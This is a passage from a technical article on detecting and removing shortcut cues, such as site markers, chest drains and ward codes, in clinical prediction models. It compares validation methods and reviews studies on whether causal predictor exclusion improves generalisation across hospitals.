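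A model may also ignore a site that is easy to identify. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show this with patients' sex instead of the site in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays. In one training set, 99.5% of the films showed either women with fluid or men without it. In the other, all four combinations of sex and diagnosis were equally common. In ResNet50 networks, a simple classifier could recover sex from the network's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.924 after the skewed training and 0.909 after the balanced training. Yet the network with skewed training was right for only about 26% of films in the combination it handled worst, and the balanced one did much better. In InceptionV3 networks, the AUC for sex fell further, from 0.877 after the skewed training to 0.758 after the balanced training,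 so how easily a trait can be recovered is somewhat related to its use.

### Comparing AUC within sites and across them

Pooled AUC compares every patient who has the disease with every patient who doesn't, including pairs from different hospitals. Within-site AUC uses only pairs from the same hospital. If w is the share of all pairs that come from the same hospital,

pooled AUC = w × AUC within hospitals + (1 − w) × AUC between hospitals.

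Suppose both patients come from the same hospital in a quarter of the pairs, and a model ranks 80% of those pairs correctly and 96% of the rest. Its pooled AUC is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.92. If excluding the shortcut predictors stops the model from recognising hospitals, it may rank 80% of both kinds of pair correctly, which would lower the pooled AUC to 0.80. Despite this drop, the model would still rank each hospital's own patients as well as before.

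A fall in internal AUC after exclusion is therefore expected, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone, since removing any useful predictor lowers AUC. The developer has to compare pooled AUC with within-site AUC to see what the model lost. If only pooled AUC falls, the model has lost its ability to recognise hospitals. If within-site AUC falls too, the model has lost something that distinguished patients at the same hospital. This could be a local habit, such as whom doctors choose to test, or a real sign of disease that was removed along with the shortcut.

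When excluding a predictor lowers within-site AUC, results from hospitals left out of training help show whether the lost information was local. If AUC at those hospitals rises or stays the same, the information was probably local. If it falls by as much as within-site AUC, the predictor was useful elsewhere as well, and the developer should reconsider the exclusion.

A model's pooled AUC can be higher than its within-site AUC even when it uses no shortcut. If one hospital's patients are older and so have more pneumonia, a model that uses age will correctly rank many of them above patients elsewhere. A model may also still use a shortcut when the two AUCs are equal. In the earlier X-ray diagram, sicker patients at every hospital get the portable machine, so recognising the machine raises both AUCs.

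### Holding out one site at a time

In internal-external cross-validation, the developer builds the model on all sites but one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this for every site. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) stresses that each round must repeat all the steps used to build the full model. If the developer excluded predictors, those steps include choosing which ones to exclude. A developer who made that choice after looking at tables from every site has already used information from the site left out.

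*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (2026) shows how much an ordinary internal test can miss. Its model estimates which dialysis patients have discrepancies in their medication records, using data on 328 patients from four centres. The AUC was 0.701 after a standard correction for overfitting, but 0.601 when the researchers left out one centre at a time and pooled the predictions. At the individual centres it was 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773. These average 0.66, so part of the drop to 0.601 comes from comparing patients at different centres, whose risks were estimated by different models. Each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, so chance probably explains some of the spread.

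The drop can be smaller than this. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* (2026), which covers 1,782 patients at four hospitals in Dhaka, AUC fell only from 0.769 on the training data to 0.753 on hospitals left out of training.

de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, explain why a simple average of the results is not enough. It ignores both the uncertainty in each site's figure and the real differences between sites. They recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates the two separately and gives a range for the performance at a new site. The range is approximately

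average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where τ is the spread of true performance between sites, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites. Suppose the average AUC over 12 sites is 0.79, with τ = 0.03 and SE = 0.01. The value of t for 12 sites is 2.23, so the AUC at a new site should fall between about 0.72 and 0.86. The average itself is much more certain, at 0.77 to 0.81, but a hospital that is thinking of adopting the model needs the wider range.

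According to de Jong and colleagues, no current method can estimate τ reliably with fewer than ten sites. Most of the multi-hospital studies described so far have fewer. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites an analysis of heart failure prediction that had data from 225 English general practices, but few developers of imaging models have a similar number of sites.

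The developer should check calibration separately, because it can vary when AUC doesn't. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.82 across Dutch hospitals, with no more variation than chance would produce. The gap between average predicted and observed risk did vary, mainly because of one hospital with few patients. De Jong and colleagues say a model's baseline risk will often need adjusting at a new site, even when its predictors have been chosen for stability.

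Leaving out sites can't expose a shortcut that all the training sites share, since the shortcut works in every round. It also can't provide an AUC for a site that supplied only cases or only non-cases, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

de Jong and colleagues go further and use the results to choose predictors. Their procedure adds predictors one at a time, favouring those that give good average performance with little variation between the sites left out. They tried it on data from 20 cohorts for atrial fibrillation and 11 studies for deep vein thrombosis, and found that it sometimes had to trade average performance for consistency. The procedure can complement a causal graph when nobody knows why sites differ. But once the results have guided the choice of predictors, they no longer give an independent test of the model.

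### Testing at a site never used

An independent test needs a site whose data were not used to choose predictors, train the model or set its alarm threshold. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against setting such a site aside during development, because the data are more useful for developing the model. It recommends leaving out one site at a time during development, then testing on new, representative data in a later study. That is sensible when data are scarce, but nobody should assume the shortcut is gone until the later study is done.

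The guidance also warns that outside data chosen for convenience can mislead. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The team trained ten published network designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital in Leeds and another in Granada, Spain. The models performed adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but poorly in Granada.

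A shortcut is only one possible reason for the poor result. The British datasets counted a film as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before and 28 days after it, whereas the Spanish dataset required the test to be within 24 hours of the film. Of the 426 positive Spanish films, 76 showed no sign of the disease. The Spanish films were also already cropped, and all came from one type of scanner.

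The better result in Leeds is also open to question. In both British datasets, the researchers counted all films from before 2019 as negative. Any change in equipment or image processing since then could therefore help a model to detect COVID-19 in Leeds just as it did in training. A test site can only show whether a model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut's path is broken there, and the developer can check this on the graph before requesting the data.

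### Editing the suspected marker

The COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues combined an external test with edits to the images. To imitate the published detectors, they used 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team built hundreds of models because published papers included training instructions rather than trained networks. Training also involves chance, so each run produces a different network.

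These models lost half of their predictive performance on outside films from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer, since one research team had published both the positive and negative films, all from the same region. But models trained on the Spanish data also did well internally and badly on the first dataset. The negative Spanish films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

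The researchers tested two other explanations for the loss. One was that complex networks are more prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had just as large a gap. The other was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, because films in publications tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap did not close.

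Maps of the pixels that most influenced the models often highlighted the laterality markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. After the swap, the positive film's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, and the negative film's odds rose about a millionfold.

Pasting anything into a film can change a prediction, so this result needs a control. DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none of those patches lowered the positive film's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's odds more. This is strong evidence that the marker itself caused the change. But the figures come from a single pair of films, so they don't show how much of the models' overall accuracy depended on markers. A developer should repeat the test on many pairs and compare the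 typical change from swapping markers with the typical change from swapping random patches.

The same test works as a check after exclusion. If the developer masks the marker both in training and in use, swapping it should not change the prediction, and any change means that the mask misses part of the marker. With tabular data, the developer can change one suspect value and keep the rest of the record the same. Either way, the test covers only cues that somebody suspects and can edit, which rules out cues like a scanner's texture, because nobody can cut it out of one film and paste it into another.

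### Shortcuts that also work at the test site

DeGrave and colleagues found another cue in how patients were positioned, which is not a sign of infection. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the film in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to its top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

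The Spanish data had the same difference in positioning, so a model that relied on it would have scored better on the external test as well. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The models lost half of their performance on the external test, and part of what remained probably came from positioning and similar cues, though the researchers did not measure how much. Still, the finding shows that a good score on an external test is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

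Chest drains, which can mislead a model in the same way at many hospitals, give a clearer measure of the problem. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on up to 24,000 films from CheXpert, a public X-ray collection. Two data science students labelled drains in the CheXpert test films, and a radiologist had labelled them in the NIH films. Each test used 300 films with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The table gives average AUCs for the largest training set.

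| Films with a collapsed lung | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

At both sources, the networks did better on films with drains, and the difference in AUC was larger at the external source (0.156, against 0.080). If every collapsed lung in the NIH test had been drained, the external AUC would have been 0.811, almost the same as the 0.810 on the mixed internal test, and a developer could easily have concluded that the model transferred perfectly. For untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, the AUC at the NIH was 0.655.

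This study compares groups of patients and doesn't edit any images, so the drain may not explain the whole difference. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which may also be easier to see. Still, splitting the external results this way requires only a label for the suspected cue. The developer can also split the results by whether the machine was portable or fixed, or by whether patients were imaged from the front or from behind.

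### Locating the evidence the model uses

When nobody knows which cue to suspect, the developer can look for the parts of the image that influence the model. Besides making pixel maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw negative films as positive and positive films as negative. The redrawn films had cloudier or clearer lungs, as they should, but often also had different markers and edges. The COVID-19 models usually assigned a redrawn film to its new class, so the redrawing had changed most of what they relied on.

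People usually inspect such images one at a time, which is slow and subjective and works only for cues they can see. Achara and colleagues developed a method called OSCAR, published in December 2025, that summarises a whole test set instead. It works like this:

1. Train two networks to compare with the model under test. One predicts the same target from data in which the target and the suspected attribute are unrelated. The other predicts the attribute itself.
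2. Divide each test image into regions, and rank the regions by how much they contribute to each network's output.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the tested model's ranking, and from the attribute network's, whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict. Then correlate what is left.

A high correlation means that the tested model relies more than the balanced network does on the regions the attribute network uses. With the skewed chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3. It was 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, again with sex as the shortcut. When the researchers raised the share of chest X-rays that broke the pattern from 0.5% to 40%, the correlation dropped towards zero. OSCAR therefore distinguished the skewed networks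 from the balanced ones, which the simple classifier for sex had barely done with ResNet50.

Locating the shortcut was harder. Achara and colleagues tested their maps by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions on the trained networks. On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify blond hair and the shortcut was gender, ResNet50's accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 21% to 75%. On the chest films it rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The signs of sex are probably spread across a chest film, partly as shadows from breast tissue, and many scanner signatures are spread out too.

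Achara and colleagues did not test OSCAR on hospitals or scanners. A developer could replace sex with the hospital, but would need cases and non-cases from each hospital to train the balanced network. The method also needs images that line up with one another. Its result is a correlation, and two networks can use the same region for different reasons. A suspicious region is worth checking with an editing test, which gives more direct evidence.

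### A worked verdict

The results in this table are invented. They describe a pneumonia detector trained on films from 12 hospitals, before and after the developer masked the markers and resampled the films so that pneumonia was equally common at every hospital.

| Check | Before | After | What a reviewer should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital identified from the film | 99% | 97% | Traces remain, but the model may not use them |
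| Pooled internal AUC | 0.92 | 0.84 | This fall is expected |
| Average AUC within hospitals | 0.81 | 0.81 | The model lost hospital recognition and no visible clinical information |
| Average AUC at hospitals left out | 0.74 | 0.79 | The model transfers better than before |
| Likely AUC at a new hospital | 0.58–0.90 | 0.72–0.86 | Performance is more predictable, but some hospitals will still do worse than average |
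| Observed cases per predicted case, hospitals left out | 0.4–2.5 | 0.5–2.1 | Each hospital must recalibrate the risks |
| Change in odds when markers are swapped | × 40 | × 1 | The mask works |
| Change in odds when random patches are swapped | × 1.3 | × 1.3 | The marker had a real effect before masking |
| AUC at a hospital never used | 0.73 | 0.79 | This agrees with the hospitals left out, but shared shortcuts could contribute |
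| The same, portable films only | 0.67 | 0.68 | Much of the 0.79 may come from recognising the machine |
| The same, fixed-machine films only | 0.68 | 0.69 | The same problem affects the other patients |

The reviewer should accept that the marker shortcut is gone but still send the model back. The model ranks patients much less accurately within each type of machine than it does overall, and hospitals have different rules about who gets the portable machine. The developer could balance the training films by machine as well as by hospital, then run the checks again. The final test needs a different hospital, because the one that exposed the problem has now influenced the model's design.

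## Whether exclusion makes models generalise better

The argument for exclusion is that, if the causal graph is correct, a model with a stable set of predictors is protected even in the worst case, however much prescribing, equipment or coding changes.

Nastl and Hardt give conditions under which no model has a smaller maximum error across sites than one that uses only causes of the target. The records must include every direct cause, and the target's own mechanism must be the same everywhere, while the other variables may change by any amount. This guarantee covers only the maximum error. When sites differ mildly, a model that uses every variable can predict much better, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations the causes-only model came out ahead only after a strong shift. Whether exclusion helps in practice is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much real sites differ.

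### Causes only against all predictors

Nastl and Hardt compared the two kinds of model on 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The records in each task fall into groups, so a model can be trained on some groups and tested externally on a new one.

They sorted the predictors using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a predictor as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set also included predictors that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. In five tasks, they also identified "anti-causal" predictors, which the target almost certainly affects.

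The diabetes task, for example, has 25 predictors. Four are causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet, which aren't classed as causal because people with diabetes have reason to change what they eat. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

The researchers trained about 42,000 models of many types. In all 16 tasks, the models with all predictors had the highest accuracy on both internal and external tests, or tied for it within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the causes-only models did little more than predict the more common outcome for every record. The models with all predictors also often lost less accuracy when tested on a new group. Causes-only models lost clearly less in only one task, hospital mortality, because they predicted the more common outcome.

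Used alone, the anti-causal predictors did no better than a constant guess on internal tests, and they failed badly on the external test in two of the five tasks. But adding them to the causal predictors improved external accuracy in all five tasks.

Some predictors were bound to be sorted wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models as a check. They dropped causal predictors one at a time, added single predictors to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of predictors per task. In 15 tasks, nothing clearly beat the full set. In the remaining task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, all the random subsets that did better lacked the code for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Dropping this predictor helped even though it was an obvious cause of the target. Nastl and Hardt don't explain why. Perhaps the code, like the ward with the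 contaminated tap, is a real cause whose effect differs from place to place.

They do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its assumptions. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. They advise developers working with data like theirs to train the best model they can on all the predictors, and they put the burden of proof on people who recommend causal methods. They also suggest that the result could arise because sites differ only in how common each kind of record is. In that case, the most accurate rule at one site is also the most accurate at the next, and a model close to that rule gains nothing from excluding predictors.

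### How far this bears on shortcuts

Keeping only causes is far stricter than excluding shortcuts. In the hospital mortality task, it leaves 5 of 7,491 predictors. A developer who excludes shortcuts would drop predictors such as ward codes and records of which tests doctors ordered, but keep stable effects of the disease. The causes-only rule does badly in diagnosis even in theory, so its poor results here are weak evidence about how well excluding only shortcuts would work.

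Some of the groups are not sites. The diabetes task divides people by race. The two intensive-care tasks use MIMIC-III, a database from a single Boston hospital, so they cannot test what happens when a model is used at another hospital where the same ward code means something else.

Two parts of the study come closer to testing shortcut exclusion. The first is the random subsets, but a random subset will rarely drop the few predictors that reflect local habits and keep nearly all the others. The second is the arguably causal set, which in some tasks includes almost every predictor (39 of 40 for sepsis, 42 of 46 for hospital readmission). In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using this set lost about as much accuracy on the new group as models using all the predictors. But Nastl and Hardt chose which predictors to exclude by asking whether each could cause the target, while a developer looking for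 shortcuts would ask whether each predictor's mechanism varies between sites.

The study is strong evidence against the causes-only rule, but only weak evidence about the effect of removing a few known site artefacts. It does show that developers should not expect exclusion to help just because the reasoning behind it was causal.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Shift Happens* that the extra predictors helped because they carry information about common causes that real tables often omit and whose frequency differs between places. Suppose poverty affects both diet and diabetes but is not recorded. Insurance type may not cause diabetes, but it is correlated with poverty, so a model that includes it can partly correct for poverty. In one of their simulations, the target rises with a predictor at every site, but a regression on the pooled records gives a negative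 slope because the hidden cause differs between sites. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved predictions at new sites.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its model that used only causal variables, trained on patients aged 75 or under, predicted well for older patients, but a version that also used the non-causal variables predicted even better.

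### An example in which both sides are right

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a small example in which keeping only causes is a mistake and using an unstable predictor is a worse one. All its variables are yes-or-no. The target depends on ten recorded causes and on a hidden factor that reverses the answer in 20% of cases. There are two other predictors:

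- The unstable predictor copies the hidden factor. The copy is nearly perfect at both training sites and random at the new site.
- The effect is a consequence of the target. It matches the target 90% of the time and otherwise copies the unstable predictor. This mechanism is the same everywhere.

The table gives the share of wrong predictions.

| Predictors in the model | Training site 1 | Training site 2 | New site |
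|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and the unstable predictor | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causes-only model is wrong one time in five at every site because it has no information about the hidden factor. The first model performs best in training but is right only about half the time at the new site.

Jalaldoust and colleagues do not list a model with all twelve predictors, but their equations imply that the most accurate one would be wrong at most about 1% of the time in training and about 27% of the time at the new site. If the developer removes the unstable predictor and keeps the other eleven, the best model follows the effect and has the 4% error shown in the last row.

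The same equations apply when the new site is less extreme. The model trained on all predictors beats the causes-only model unless the unstable predictor differs from the hidden factor in more than about 36% of cases there. But removing only the unstable predictor improves on the all-predictor model once that rate passes about 9%. Between those two rates, a study like Nastl and Hardt's would find that using all predictors beats using only the causes, even though dropping the unstable predictor alone would beat both.

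Following the graph strictly is a mistake here too. The effect takes a tenth of its values from the unstable predictor, so it fails the stability test, and graph pruning would discard it and keep only the ten causes. Yet the effect matches the target in at least 90% of cases at any site. The test shows whether a site can change the prediction at all, but the developer needs to know by how much. Jalaldoust and colleagues use the training data and the selection diagram to estimate a model's largest possible error at a new site.

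### How different the sites have to be

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work through a case with continuous variables. The target is the sum of two causes plus random noise, and each of two symptoms is the target plus its own noise. All noise terms have variance 1. In a new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift upwards by t, while the other symptom's mechanism stays the same.

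A model with all four predictors gives a weight of one third to the causes' sum and to each symptom. The shift in the unstable symptom therefore moves every prediction by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the mean squared error:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All four predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
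| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.11 |

Excluding the unstable symptom pays once t exceeds about 1.2. Keeping only the causes pays once it exceeds about 2.4.

The added error grows with the square of the shift, so a few unusual hospitals can determine whether exclusion lowers the average error. Suppose nine hospitals out of ten have no shift and the tenth has a shift of 5. Excluding the unstable symptom then lowers the average error from 0.61 to 0.50, even though it makes predictions worse at nine of the ten hospitals. A developer who tested at three of the ten, chosen at random, would miss the shifted hospital 70% of the time and conclude that exclusion does harm. Benchmarks with only a few test groups probably have the same problem.

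### Choosing with a few local records

Kostin and colleagues mainly ask whether causal knowledge still helps when the developer has a few labelled records from the new site. In their scenario, a developer who isn't sure which predictors are stable trains one candidate model on the old data for each plausible set of stable predictors, then uses the new records to choose among the models.

This takes roughly log(N)/Δ records, where N is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in error between the good candidates and the bad ones. Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates, no method can reliably take advantage of the better one using far fewer than 1/Δ records. In the symptom example, the gap grows with t², so it takes very little data to spot a large shift.

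Their procedure first fits a local model to some of the new records alone and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from the local model's. If no candidate survives, the developer uses the local model. Otherwise the procedure blends the survivors, drops those that are far from the blend, and repeats. The first step keeps the result from being much worse than the local model.

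They simulated the symptom example with four and with eight labelled records. When the shift was small, the procedure chose the model with all predictors. When it was large, the procedure chose the stable set even if the candidates included every possible subset, which is equivalent to having no graph. The graph helped at medium shifts, where four records were too few to rule out the unstable models and a shorter list of candidates gave lower error. The differences were smaller with eight records. A graph is therefore most useful when a site has almost no labelled data, and least useful when a few records are enough to show that the old model has failed.

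Kostin and colleagues also ran tests on real data, though not from hospitals. One used a light tunnel, a laboratory apparatus with sensors that researchers can disturb. The procedure had data from three conditions and a few records from a fourth. The other test predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, in untouched cells and in cells that researchers had altered. They present both tests as support for their theory. In the gene data, no set of predictors passed a check for stability across the training conditions, so they had to use all 512 subsets as candidates. They attribute the failure to the many unmeasured variables. Hospital records also omit many causes, so a developer may run into the same problem.

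### Tests on hospital records

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical test of a causal method, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. It tested anchor regression, which came close to the best results in the bicycle rental test. Anchor regression keeps the predictors and limits how far the model can exploit differences between sites, by penalising a model whose average error differs between the training databases. Londschien and colleagues also built a version for decision trees.

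The models predicted creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With the tree version, the penalty reduced the mean squared error by around 1% at four of the databases left out of training, and by around 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine. These reductions are small, but at several databases it took about twice as many local patients to match the best penalised model as to match the unpenalised one.

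Those gains depend on choosing the right penalty strength, which is hard. Choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time tended to give a penalty that suited similar hospitals but was too weak for the most dissimilar ones. Still, the benefit was largest where the new site was least like the old ones, which agrees with the theory. The result is also one of the few positive ones on this kind of data. Londschien and colleagues note that in earlier large comparisons, methods designed for new sites often failed to beat simple baselines.

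In *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance*, Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) removed predictors from models of death in hospital, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. They trained the models on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019 at the same hospital. The model with all predictors got significantly worse over time at predicting long stays and sepsis.

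Two ordinary selection methods kept between 3.7% and 12.6% of the predictors and did about as well as the full model in both periods. Most of the predictors were evidently redundant, but dropping them did not protect the models against change. Causal selection generally kept even fewer predictors and had mixed results. Its larger predictor set improved calibration in the later period only for long stays, while maintaining performance in the earlier period. Retraining did help. Models refitted to 2017–2019 data with the predictors chosen from 2008–2010 data generally matched models trained on the later data with every predictor.

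This is also a weak test of shortcut exclusion because, as Ploddi and colleagues describe it, the causal selection kept either the Markov blanket or the target's direct causes and effects, without looking for selection nodes.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a learned graph. The study used two groups of patients with spinal cord injuries. One group, of 250, was for research on pressure injuries developed in hospital, and the other covered 266 operations on pressure injuries. An algorithm learned a graph from the variables shared by both groups, under the rule that later events cannot cause earlier ones, and used it to improve a separate graph for each group.

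The Markov blankets from these graphs did at least as well as automatic selection for four of five outcomes. For one complication, the blanket gave an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.752 for all 75 candidate variables. The gain and the dataset were both small. The result suggests that fewer predictors can be enough, but because both groups came from the same Swiss centre, it doesn't show whether those predictors would work at other centres.

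Li and colleagues tested transfer separately, on benchmarks with known causal graphs. They used the graph to adjust a pretrained tabular model's attention to each variable. Under a shift between training and test data, AUC rose by 0.011, or by 0.029 when they could tune the strength of the adjustment on data with the same kind of shift. A random graph gave no gain, so the improvement came from the causal information. They found that the model should emphasise the target's direct and indirect causes if mechanisms have changed, and the target's Markov blanket if only the mix of patients has changed.

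None of these studies removed only the predictors that experts had marked as site artefacts, trained a model on the remaining tabular hospital data, and tested it at several new hospitals. The closest evidence comes from imaging research, such as the balanced cohort in the pneumonia study, which had only a small external test. Ploddi and colleagues say the most important gap in the field is the lack of comparisons on simulated and real data, and warn that all the graph-based methods rely on strong assumptions about the causal structure.

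### The case for local models

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a model that works everywhere. Futoma and colleagues argued in 2020, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, that demanding broad generalisability can rule out models that would be clinically useful in one hospital. Van Calster and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2023 in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. As Ploddi and colleagues summarise it, an external test covers one dataset at one time, and the population may have changed by the time doctors use the model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend building and testing models on more varied data.

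Where local data exist, fitting models locally appears to work better than excluding predictors. In the emergency departments that Barak-Corren and colleagues studied, refitting recovered most of the AUC that models lost when moved to a new site, a far larger gain than any causal method has shown on hospital records. In the study by Lemmon and colleagues, retraining also restored performance when predictor selection did not.

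Londschien and colleagues compared a model trained on outside data, the same model refitted to local patients, and a model trained only on local patients, as the number of local patients grew. The outside model did best when there were very few local patients, and the refitted model did best when there were more. With enough local patients, the outside data added nothing. The number of local patients at which the best option changes depends on how unusual the hospital is. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside model for creatinine. They also cite earlier work on the same data in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

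But local fitting needs labelled records. A hospital that is just starting to use a model has none, and for a rare disease it may wait years for enough of them. Updating also takes staff and money, which is why Ploddi and colleagues would prefer models that need no adjustment. A locally fitted model also learns local practices, which can change without warning. If it relies on which patients get the portable machine, it will fail when the hospital buys a second one, and nobody will know until new outcomes come in.

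A new hospital can combine the two approaches by starting with a model that excludes the riskiest predictors and refitting it as records accumulate. It can then bring back a local predictor such as the ward code, provided someone checks the model whenever the wards or the equipment change.

### When exclusion pays and when it costs

A developer can measure how much within-site AUC drops when a predictor is excluded, but mostly has to infer how much the exclusion improves generalisation. That improvement depends on how far the predictor's mechanism might change at hospitals that have supplied no data, which the developer can judge only from the causal graph and from people who know those hospitals.

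Excluding a watermark or a ward code is clearly worthwhile, since a model with good clinical predictors loses little without either. If exclusion lowers AUC by 0.01 and the model will go unchanged to hospitals with no labelled records, the protection against failure is worth that small loss, even if most of those hospitals turn out to be much like the training ones. Exclusion is worth more still if avoiding disastrous performance at one hospital matters more than a slightly better average.

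Exclusion reduces accuracy most when the predictor is a proxy for something that nobody recorded. If a table has no severity score, for instance, a model may be much less accurate without the lactate order. Keeping that predictor may then be better if the hospitals have similar ordering rules.

Many predictors are harder to judge than a ward code. For those, the developer can hold out each training site in turn and compare performance with and without the predictor, both on average and at the worst site. If excluding the predictor makes little difference, the developer should follow the graph, because the held-out sites may not include one like the tenth hospital.
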